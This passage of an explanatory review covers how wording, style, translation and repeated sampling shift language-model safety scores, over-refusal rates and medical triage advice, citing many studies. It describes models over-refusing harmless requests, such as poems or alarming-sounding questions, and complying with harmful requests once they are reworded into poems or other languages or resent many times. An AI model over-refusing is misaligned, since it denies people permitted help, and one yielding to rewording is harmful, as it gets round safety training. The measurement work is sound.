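They tested it on three models and six styles. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points relative to the model before fine-tuning. Usefulness is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on harmless instructions in the same style, adjusted for length.

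| Style | Compliance: no safety examples | Compliance: examples in mixed styles | Compliance: SafeStyle | Usefulness: no safety examples | Usefulness: SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | +8.6 | +7.0 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +16.8 | +16.6 |
| News | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 | +7.5 | +7.2 |
| Legal | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 | +19.7 | +16.4 |
| Shakespearean | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
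| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

After fine-tuning with SafeStyle, compliance was below its original level in all 18 combinations of model and style. The largest fall was 50.5 points, for Qwen 2.5 3B on requests for answers in Shakespearean English, so that model must have complied with at least half of those requests before fine-tuning. For Llama, matching the style also made the largest difference in Shakespearean English, where SafeStyle lowered compliance by 27 points more than examples in mixed styles did. The difference was about 18 points for poems and legal documents, and less than one point for lists.

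The advantage of matching also shrank when the training data was more varied. On Dolly-15K, a real set of instructions in many styles, fine-tuning without safety examples raised Llama's compliance by 41.6 points. With ordinary safety examples, compliance fell by 3.7 points instead, and with SafeStyle it fell by 4.5. Matching therefore helps most when developers adapt a model to a single format, such as legal drafting.

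SafeStyle reduced usefulness slightly on average, but the effect was uneven. Compared with fine-tuning without safety examples, usefulness fell by about half a point for Llama and one point for Qwen, and did not fall for Gemma 3 12B. The largest drop was 5.6 points, for Qwen in Shakespearean English. Among the seven approaches that Xiao and colleagues compared, including no defence, SafeStyle ranked first on safety and fourth on usefulness. Adding more safety examples reduced compliance further but also made the answers less useful.

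This measure of usefulness would detect a model that refused every request for a poem. Because it uses ordinary instructions, it would be less likely to detect one that refused harmless requests for sounding alarming. A test for whether SafeStyle causes that kind of over-refusal could use harmless counterparts to the harmful requests, with alarming words and in the same six styles.

For these six styles, the success of so few examples also favours mismatched generalisation over competing objectives as the cause. It is weaker evidence about long poems or scholarly tasks, where the request itself may be hard to recognise.

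### No plain version is neutral

A presentation gap depends on the baseline as well as the rewrite. Suppose a model complies with 5% of the bare aims in a benchmark, 10% of the original requests and 13% of the same requests in a fearful tone. The gap for fear is 3 points when measured from the original requests and 8 points when measured from the bare aims. Both figures are correct, but two studies that each reported one of them for the same model could appear to disagree.

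SORRY-Bench is a good example because it uses plain requests as the baseline for its 20 other forms. Xiao and colleagues found inflation on this benchmark in 34 of the 36 models they tested, so the compliance rates for its plain requests may already include an effect of style. That would make the gaps for the other forms look smaller.

Vocabulary can bias a baseline in the opposite direction. Golchin and Wetter point out that the wording of benchmark requests makes bad intent far more obvious than most real wrongdoers would. The plain rate may therefore be lower than it would be for realistic requests, and if a rewrite also softens the wording, its style will seem more effective than it is.

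Changing one word in a request can make a model less likely to refuse it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied harmless requests that eight open models tended to refuse. Replacing one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word the model was not sensitive to changed refusals by at most 2 points. The researchers conclude that a benchmark's refusal rate depends on the words in its requests, and that testers should control for vocabulary.

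Stripping a request down to a bare phrase does not solve the problem, because a bare phrase is itself an unusual style. Few people type a harmful aim with no verb or question and expect a useful answer. Xiao and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report results for the bare aims and the styled versions separately, so that readers can see how much of a model's score depends on each. For a study of how safe a model is in ordinary use, the most informative baseline is probably a direct question in the words people actually use, rather than either of these versions.

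## How far one wording misstates a model's safety

Most safety tests use only one wording of each request, so the choice of plain wording can affect a model's score. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 370 harmful requests, each in five forms, to measure how much a test with a single wording misses. They also sent one form repeatedly to see how often a label changes when the request stays the same, which Bisconti and colleagues did not do in their poetry experiment.

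### Five forms of 370 requests

The requests come from HarmBench and AdvBench. There are 100 each on physical harm, cyber abuse and fraud, and 70 on violent wrongdoing. Zhou and colleagues kept the original English wording as one form and produced four others.

- **Paraphrase:** Google Translate put the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and then back into English.
- **Chinese:** Machine translation put the whole request into Chinese.
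- **Mixed:** A program kept the English sentence but replaced its noun phrases with Chinese ones.
- **Indirect:** DeepSeek-V3 turned the request into an indirect or hypothetical question.

None of the four new forms is a genre, so the study's method is more useful here than its rates. Translation software does not refuse harmful text, whereas a language model asked to rewrite it may refuse or tone it down. But three of the four forms depend on translation software, so they are less varied than they look.

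Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies, comparing each with the original request. It also judged whether each rewrite kept the original intent, and found that 94% of both the mixed and the Chinese versions did, as did 92% of the paraphrases and 82% of the indirect questions. Some of the indirect questions had become abstract and lost the request for practical help. Excluding the rewrites that failed this check made little difference to the main result, but because the same model made both judgments, a single misunderstanding could affect both.

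### No form was the worst for every model

The table shows the compliance rate for each form. The average weights the five forms equally, and the union is the share of requests that got an unsafe reply in at least one form.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
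| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

Zhou and colleagues compared each new form with the original using McNemar's test, and corrected for having run 20 tests. Six differences were significant, five of them falls in compliance. The only significant rise was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where 24 requests became unsafe and 2 became safe. The tests could easily have missed smaller effects, because in half of the comparisons no more than 26 requests changed label.

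The share of requests that got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form ranged from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 13.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied less often in each of the four new forms than in the original. But because different requests failed in different forms, the share it complied with in at least one of the five forms was almost twice the original rate.

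The title's claim that single prompts "underestimate" the problem holds when counting the requests a model fulfils in at least one form, but not when averaging compliance across forms. For three of the five models, the original wording gave a higher compliance rate than the average of the five forms. A tester who used only the original wording would have overstated Gemini 2.5 Pro's average compliance across these forms, but understated how many of the 370 requests it fulfils in at least one of them.

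### Five tries find more than one

A union has the same problem as Panda and Rai's figures by model, because it grows with the number of tries even if wording makes no difference. If every request has a 5% chance of drawing an unsafe reply on each independent try, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in five tries is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A tester should therefore compare five forms with five repeats of one form, not with a single try.

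With more tries, the share of requests that have drawn at least one unsafe reply grows more slowly if the same requests keep failing. If 5% of requests always draw an unsafe reply and the rest never do, five tries still find only 5%. A single run would also find about 5% if every request had a 5% chance of drawing an unsafe reply, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent each of 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreak methods, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. The earlier comparison had reported 31% for a single try of the same requests and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, each of which also had about 50 tries. Most of the other methods scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges,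 so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but repetition alone seems to have done better than most of the methods.

The 83% comes from a test at a very high temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Chouldechova and colleagues used 2.0, whereas at 0 the model always chooses the most likely next word. In a related test on the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. This happened because more requests went from having practically no chance of success on each try to having a small one, which adds up to a large chance over 49 tries.

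The 83% figure also doesn't mean that most of the replies were dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that fulfilling the ten requests about political activities would clearly break the relevant usage policy in only one case.

Repeating a request also elicits harmful answers at an ordinary temperature, though it can take many more tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plain harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times each at a temperature of 1.0. With a single reply at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over the 10,000 tries, it did so at least once for 74%. For OLMo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Few people would ask 10,000 times, but a program could, and a popular service may receive similar requests that often.

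Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewrites could change a request's chance of drawing a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Wording can therefore have an effect beyond that of repetition, and a tester needs to repeat each wording several times to separate the two.

### The noise floor of replies

The noise floor is how often a verdict changes when the same input is run again. To measure it, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of all 370 requests five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, at a temperature of 0. The responses still varied, and 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording, but no request that got a safe response the first time got an unsafe one in a repeat, from either model. With 370 requests, finding no such cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Rewording had revealed unsafe responses to 9.2% of the requests in GPT-4o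 mini and 6.2% in DeepSeek-V3, so randomness cannot explain those results.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure the floor for the other three models, which include Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one with the largest effect.

They offer a second argument against the trap, but it is weaker than the repeats, which support the conclusion. They calculate that the unions would have been 26 to 58% if the five forms had failed independently, well above the 12 to 28% they observed. However, pure noise can also produce a low union if it affects only some requests. Suppose 10% of requests fail half the time in any wording and the others never fail. One try would produce failures on 5% of requests and five tries on 9.7%, far below the 22.6% expected under independence, even though wording has no effect.

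A floor of zero is not typical. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 requests from the same two benchmarks on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each temperature. Depending on the model, 5 to 12% of the requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0, and 13 to 24% did at temperature 1.0.

Several differences help explain the contrast. Larsen used three labels (refused, partly complied and complied), which gives a reply more ways to change category. When Larsen pooled all the temperatures and merged the partial replies into one of the other two groups, the share of requests that changed label fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on the group. Some changes came from the judge, which occasionally gave identical replies different labels. Larsen's set also includes requests for copyrighted text, which Zhou's four topics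 leave out. Of those requests, 89% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed.

A tester therefore has to measure the floor for the models, requests, labels and temperature in their own study. Zhou and colleagues expect the union to be larger at the temperatures people normally use, and they are probably right. But at those temperatures, five repeats of the original wording would also find more unsafe replies, so the part of the union due to wording could grow or shrink.

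### Any change, or this change

Repeats show whether changing the text matters, but not whether the particular change matters. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this using 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answers to 14.9% of the questions, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure is weak evidence of gender bias.

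If a neutral prose paraphrase changes as many safety labels as a poem or a slang version does, there is little reason to attribute the changes to verse or slang. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) shows how much ordinary paraphrasing can affect the safety of replies to dual-use requests, which could serve either a harmful or a harmless purpose. The benchmark has five paraphrases of each request. On average, all five replies were safe for 53% of requests, all five were unsafe for 21%, and 25% got a mixture. About 47% of requests therefore got at least one unsafe reply.

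This problem affects counts of changed labels more than a large net gap. Paraphrasing can turn unsafe replies safe or safe replies unsafe, and these changes partly cancel out in an average. In Zhou's study, paraphrasing changed the compliance rate by −5.1 to +1.6 points. The poetry study tested different models, but rewording alone is unlikely to explain most of its 35-point gap. It could easily explain gaps of two or three points, such as those for emotional tone.

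### Three ways to combine several forms

The invented results below come from three models, each tested on the same 100 requests in five forms.

| Model | Plain | Memo | Slang | Poem | Memoir | Average | Worst form | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

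Model A fails on the same ten requests in every form. Model B fails on a different ten in each form, and model C fails only in verse.

The three models have the same average, which is how often each would comply if requests arrived equally in all five forms. The average is the right measure for ordinary use as long as the tester weights the forms by how common they are.

The worst-form rate is the highest rate for any one form. It estimates how often someone would succeed by putting every request into the most effective form. Developers can also use it to see whether one genre needs attention, which is the case only for model C.

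The union counts the requests that someone could get fulfilled by trying all five forms. Models B and C are equally exposed to such a person, but extra training on poems would help only C. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that papers have used the label "Top-1" for both the union and the worst-form rate, so a reader may have to check a paper's method to see which one it reports.

Chance also inflates the worst-form rate, though less than it inflates the union, because the tester picks the form after seeing the results. If all five forms had a true rate of 10% and the tester ran 370 separate requests in each, the highest of the five results would average nearly 12% by chance. Using half of the requests to find the worst form and the other half to measure it removes this bias.

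Repeating the plain requests also shows how much of the union of failures across forms comes from rewording. If each of model B's plain requests had an independent 10% chance of failing on each try, 41% of them would fail at least once in five tries, so rewording would explain little of a 50% union. If the same 10% of requests failed every time and no others did, rewording would account for the other 40 points.

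Zhou and colleagues find that the union exceeds the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 points, with margins of error that exclude zero for every model. The size of the difference is more informative than whether the margins exclude zero. The union can never be smaller than the worst form, and one extra failure in another form makes it larger.

They also calculated how much of the union a smaller test would find.

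| Forms tested | Share of the five-form union found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 5 | 100% |

These are averages over the five models and every possible choice of forms. For a single form, the share ranged from 37% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The original wording found about 58%, slightly more than a form chosen at random. Five forms find 100% only by definition, and a sixth that exposed new failures would lower every other figure in the table, so the table doesn't show that three forms are enough for any test. Zhou and colleagues present the numbers as a description of how far these five forms overlap, and five genres might overlap much less.

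### Harmless requests in the same form

A model scores better on all three measures when it refuses. Suppose two models each comply with 5% of harmful requests in prose and none in verse. The first answers 95 out of 100 harmless requests written as poems, and the second refuses all 100. The second has learned to refuse poetry, but nobody could tell from the harmful requests alone. This is why Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 0.6% on harmful poems was hard to interpret.

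A safety test in verse also needs benign counterparts to its harmful prompts, run in both verse and prose. If a model refuses 2% of the benign prompts in prose but 40% in verse, part of its apparent safety in verse comes from refusing verse in general.

Testing for over-refusal goes back to Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), who observed in *XSTEST* that a model that refused every prompt would be "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%. They also made small edits to the safe questions to create 200 unsafe ones, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

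Zhou and colleagues tested the 250 safe questions in their five forms. The models answered the original wording but refused at least one other for between 6% (both GPT models) and 18% (DeepSeek-V3) of the questions. Rewording seems to cause needless refusals as well as unsafe answers, as one would expect if the models' decisions were generally unstable rather than only too permissive.

They consider this result provisional because the harmless and harmful requests are not matched item by item. The two sets cover different topics, so DeepSeek-V3's 18% on one and 6.2% on the other may reflect the topics as much as the harm. A firmer test would need pairs of requests that differ only in whether they are harmful. Another reason for caution is that the noise floor of zero comes from the harmful requests, and harmless ones that look dangerous may be less stable. Many of the safe questions also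 depend on a double meaning, like "coke", which translation can easily lose or change.

The original XSTest questions, when asked in prose, are probably now too easy to distinguish between the leading models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several over-refusal sets on six commercial models in August 2026 and found the classic sets close to saturated. Newer collections include *FalseReject* (2025), which pairs harmless requests that look unsafe with answers that developers can use in training. XSTest could still be useful in a study of genre, since a model that refuses almost none of the questions in prose could refuse many more of them in verse.

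In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) come closer to the matched design that Zhou's study lacked. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, each set repeating one task with proteins from a benign, a borderline and a dual-use source. They sent every prompt five times to 19 models, whose overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating the levels of risk, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Even the highest-risk prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing them is not always right. But the design would suit a study of genre well, because researchers could write the same poem or memo around a harmful request and a harmless one.

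Researchers disagree about whether safer models refuse more harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models. One of them, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless requests in one benchmark and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026), with different models and requests, reports a strong rank correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and over-refusal. Its Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of harmless borderline questions. A low rate of harmful compliance is a reason to suspect over-refusal if the second result is typical, but is no guide to it if the first is. Either way, testers need to include harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

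## Medical advice when patients write differently

A model can harm people by answering an ordinary question badly, even if it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which tells the public how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that no clinician checks the advice before it reaches the patient. Wrongly telling a patient to wait is more dangerous than wrongly telling them to hurry, because it can delay life-saving treatment. If the advice depends on how someone types, people who write anxiously or in poor English could get worse care for the same illness. Tests of this risk use the paired design, but they count changed or mistaken advice instead of compliance.

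### Nine changes to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a medical summary generated by GPT-4, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They had removed cases in which the patient's sex mattered, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

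The researchers altered each message in nine ways. Llama 3 8B made four of the changes, which were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges, and making the language more colourful with exclamations and intensifiers. A simple program made the other five, such as adding typing errors or extra white space. Most of the changes represented a kind of patient. For example, hedging represented patients with health anxiety, and typing errors represented patients with limited English or little experience with computers.

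Each model answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or use a resource such as a test or referral. The researchers also reran the unaltered messages and subtracted the changes in advice that occurred between those runs. The table gives the results for managing at home, in percentage points.

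| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | +12.9 | +6.5 | +5.9 |
| Uncertain language | +9.8 | +3.0 | +2.3 |
| Gender swapped | +7.8 | +5.2 | +5.1 |
| Gender removed | +7.4 | +3.1 | +3.3 |
| Typing errors | +7.0 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | +6.8 | +3.5 | +3.1 |
| Extra white space | +6.4 | +3.6 | +3.1 |
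| All lower case | +6.0 | +5.2 | +4.6 |
| All capitals | +5.4 | +3.6 | +2.9 |

The last column covers only the messages that had a clinician's answer, which were about 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit posts. There were 208 messages in total, so a change of six points is about 12 messages. Advice about seeing a clinician changed less, by 0.9 to 5.4 points, and advice about resources by 0.3 to 6.9 points.

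Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so fewer mistakes of other kinds must have offset the extra advice to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues say they wanted to show that answers change, not that they reliably change in one direction. The paper's figure of 7 to 9% describes changes in either direction, and changes towards managing at home rose by between 1.0 and 6.5 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported the 7 to 9% as an increase in suggestions to self-manage.

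A second experiment measured diagnostic accuracy in 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology. Seven of the changes, all except uncertain and colourful language, lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the model read a written case and 7.6 points when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns, so the figures for these cases don't support the researchers' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse.

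### When hesitation is clinical evidence

A pharmacist should respond differently to "I took my tablet this morning" and "I think I took my tablet this morning", although they differ by only two words. The second patient may have missed the tablet, but telling them to take one now could lead to a double dose. Harmful requests rarely raise this problem, because a model should refuse them however unsure the user sounds.

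Hedging can change the right advice even when patients report the same symptom. Suppose a symptom raises the chance of a serious illness from 1% to 10%, and a doctor wants to see anyone whose chance is above 5%. If patients who state the symptom firmly actually have it 95% of the time, their chance of the illness is about 9.6%. If patients who hedge actually have the symptom only 40% of the time, their chance of the illness is 4.6%. A model would then be right to advise only the first group to come in.

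Colourful language poses a similar problem, because an intensifier can make pain sound more severe. Emotion may also convey what a patient wants. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three commercial models on aneurysms that had not burst, using patients who feared a rupture and patients who feared the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro began with its recommendation in 30% of replies to patients who feared the treatment and 4.5% of replies to those who feared a rupture. These two fears point towards different choices, and a good doctor would take them into account.

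Even a patient's gender is sometimes relevant to the right medical advice. Excluding cancers of the reproductive organs from an evaluation does not exclude every illness that is more common in one sex, such as gout in men or lupus in women.

Gourabathina and colleagues kept the structured parts of the records, such as diagnoses and medication, and assessed the rewrites by hand. They do not report having clinicians check that the medical facts were unchanged. One of the paper's examples of gender removal still has a gender field, which reads "male" although the original patient was a woman.

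The objection mostly doesn't apply to lower case and extra white space, since neither normally gives a doctor any information about an illness. It applies slightly more to the other mechanical changes, because capitals and exclamation marks can suggest distress, and a typing error can garble the name of a drug or its dose. The result for lower case is therefore better evidence of a fault than the larger result for colourful language. Lower case raised changes in advice about managing at home by 6.0 points, and wrong changes towards staying at home by 4.6 points.

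However, an appendix to the paper casts doubt on even this result. The researchers repeated the experiment at temperature 0 and reported that 24% of recommendations changed, assuming that none would change by chance. But their table also shows a 24% change for unaltered messages. For managing at home, lower case added only 0.4 percentage points to the figure for unaltered messages, colourful language 1.5 and a gender swap 8.5. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the size of the purely typographical effects remains uncertain.

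### Doctors read the rewrites too

Another way to address the objection is to give clinicians the same rewrites. If they change their advice, the rewrite may have changed the medical case. If only the model changes its advice, the wording is more likely to be the cause.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. Three students read each version of a case, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers concluded that the students' answers were more consistent than the models' when gender or style changed. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other.

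That measure is a poor choice here because it depends on how varied the answers are as well as how consistent they are. Someone who recommends managing at home in 40% of cases, and changes one answer in ten, scores about 0.51 bits. A model that recommends it in 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores 0.14 bits. The models in this study almost never recommended managing at home, so they would have scored low however consistent they were.

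The students changed their advice more than the models did when GPT-4 rewrote a case as a conversation or a summary. After reading summaries, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and ordered about 20% fewer resources. The researchers suggest that the rewriting may have hidden or omitted medical information. If so, the students had reason to change their advice, and the models' consistency may reflect a failure to detect what was missing.

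*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. For each original case, the majority view of three physicians was taken as the correct answer. GPT-4o then edited the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender and to add uncertain or colourful language. GPT-4o was about as accurate as individual physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the language was colourful.

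The researchers kept only the rewrites for which the physicians' majority view stayed the same, to exclude any that might have changed the case. The table shows the change in accuracy on these cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite.

| Model | Manage at home | See a clinician | Use a resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
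| MedGemma 27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

This is the best evidence that some models react to wording when doctors do not. The drops for DeepSeek and Qwen are too large for a few faulty rewrites to explain. MedGemma was the steadiest but also the least accurate on the original cases, at 74%.

The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points on the same cases, but this is weak evidence that they were steady, because the researchers had selected the cases on which the physicians' judgments agreed across versions. Among all cases, the majority view changed in 9 to 27%, depending on the rewrite and the question, and it changed about as often for gender as for tone. Some of those changes probably reflect disagreement between physicians, since different physicians read each version. Having a second panel read the unaltered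 cases would have shown how often the majority view changes because of such disagreement alone.

The two papers also differ in the direction of the errors they report. In *The Medium is the Message*, rewrites changed some recommendations from seeking care to managing at home. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewrites often made this more common. The two experiments used different models, and the earlier one extracted its answers from free-text replies while the later one asked for a yes or no. Because errors can go in either direction, testers should count both kinds, even though missing a serious illness is usually worse.

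### Women, men and guessed gender

*The Medium is the Message* also reports that altered messages led to worse advice for women than for men. Under most alterations, advice about seeing a clinician changed more often for women, and women were more often wrongly told they didn't need to go. With extra white space, models made about 7% more errors for women. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men under several alterations, but women were still more often wrongly told to stay at home.

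These comparisons are between different patients with different illnesses, so the mix of cases could explain part of the gap. A gender swap is a better test because it compares two versions of the same case. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most gaps between originally female and originally male cases were not significant. The exception was MedGemma, which was less accurate about clinic visits for the originally female cases. The gap remained after the swap, when those patients appeared as men. If the stated gender had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it, so the cases themselves are a more likely explanation.

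Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The best model was right only 55% of the time, yet advice differed between patients guessed to be female and those guessed to be male. In the cancer set, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it guessed were female. It may have treated their symptoms as less urgent because it guessed they were female, or it may have guessed "female" because their cases seemed less urgent. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

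### The matched guise

Sociolinguists have long studied what people infer about a speaker from language alone. In the matched-guise technique, which *Aligning to What?* (2025) traces to work by Lambert and colleagues in 1960, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' character. In the strictest form, one bilingual person makes both recordings without the listeners knowing, so any difference in ratings comes from the language rather than the voice.

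Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and translations of them into standard American English. They also used unpaired tweets, which are more realistic but can differ in topic.

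The procedure has three steps.

1. The tester places a tweet in a sentence that describes its author and leaves the description unfinished.
2. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
3. The tester compares the probabilities for the two dialects. The text never mentions race.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "rude", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials with a tweet by the defendant as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they selected death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These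 figures combine the paired and unpaired tweets, so differences in topic may contribute to the gaps, although the researchers found similar results in both sets.

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. Training with human feedback had improved what models stated openly but had no clear effect on their response to dialect. Similarly, training can teach a model to refuse a harmful request in plain prose but not in another form.

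Those models are now old, but the response to dialect has persisted in newer ones. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated and less employable, though the difference in employability was statistically significant for 14. The contrast with models' openly stated attitudes is less consistent, since in *Aligning to What?* those attitudes towards African Americans were negative too.

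*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model compared two dialect versions of a text directly than when it rated them separately. Separate ratings are closer to ordinary use, in which a model sees a message in only one dialect.

One possible cause is that African American English is rare in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training sets. The paper also cites evidence that reward models, which score replies during training, tend to give lower scores to text in the dialect.

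The objection about hesitation applies much less to dialect, because a good translation leaves the speaker's certainty unchanged. But the matched guise measures a judgement about the speaker, and SORRY-Bench used dialect to test whether a model would fulfil a harmful request. Neither shows whether a patient who writes in dialect would get worse medical advice.

### Complete records and newer models

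Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, tested much newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and found that register had almost no effect on diagnosis. Xia rewrote 400 real hospital cases in six registers: neutral, very polite, less educated, anxious, dialectal and medically well informed. Xia first listed the facts that every version had to keep, such as when the illness began, its main symptom and which symptoms were absent. Any version that departed from the list had to be rewritten. Clinicians also compared the facts in the Chinese and English versions.

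In Chinese, diagnostic accuracy ranged from 97.9 to 99.1% across the registers for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 97.5 to 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and from 96.7 to 97.8% for Gemini 4. The English results were similar. Xia decided in advance that a difference of less than three percentage points would not matter clinically. For two other models, GPT-6.2 Sol and Qwen4-Max, some margins of error extended past three points, so a difference slightly above that threshold is still possible.

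Xia also compared the wording of the replies. Repeated replies to the same text had an average overlap of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing the register lowered this by at most 0.016. The measure counts shared words or pairs of characters, although Xia calls it semantic, so adding "not" to a recommendation would barely change the score.

The cases were also easy, because they involved common illnesses with typical symptoms and the model was given the hospital department the patient had attended. Xia did not score advice about urgency, where a small change in judgement can move a patient from one category to another. The results are good evidence that register rarely changes a straightforward diagnosis in the best current models, but they do not settle whether it changes triage.

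Xia suggests that register matters more in conversation, where a patient's answers affect what the model asks next. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) fits this view. In its simulated consultations, broken language substantially lowered diagnostic accuracy, while emotion had a modest effect. But a patient who struggles to explain a symptom may also give the model less information, even if the underlying case is the same.

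Giving a model the whole case at once does not always prevent the problem. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested clinical models on complete cases that another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had retold in a patient's voice, with an automated check that the facts were preserved. It reports that accuracy fell. Its retellings may have been harder than Xia's, or its models weaker.

Scoring can also create an effect where there is none. When Xia counted how many key terms from the list of facts appeared in the replies, the share fell from 37.1% for the neutral register to 30.3% for the less educated one. For the main symptom, it fell from 40.4% to 10.7%. The models had often repeated the patient's everyday words instead of the medical terms on the list. Xia compared Gemini 4's replies to these two registers for all 400 cases and found that the wording of the diagnosis differed in 22, but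 only in detail.

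## Whether safety judges grade style or content

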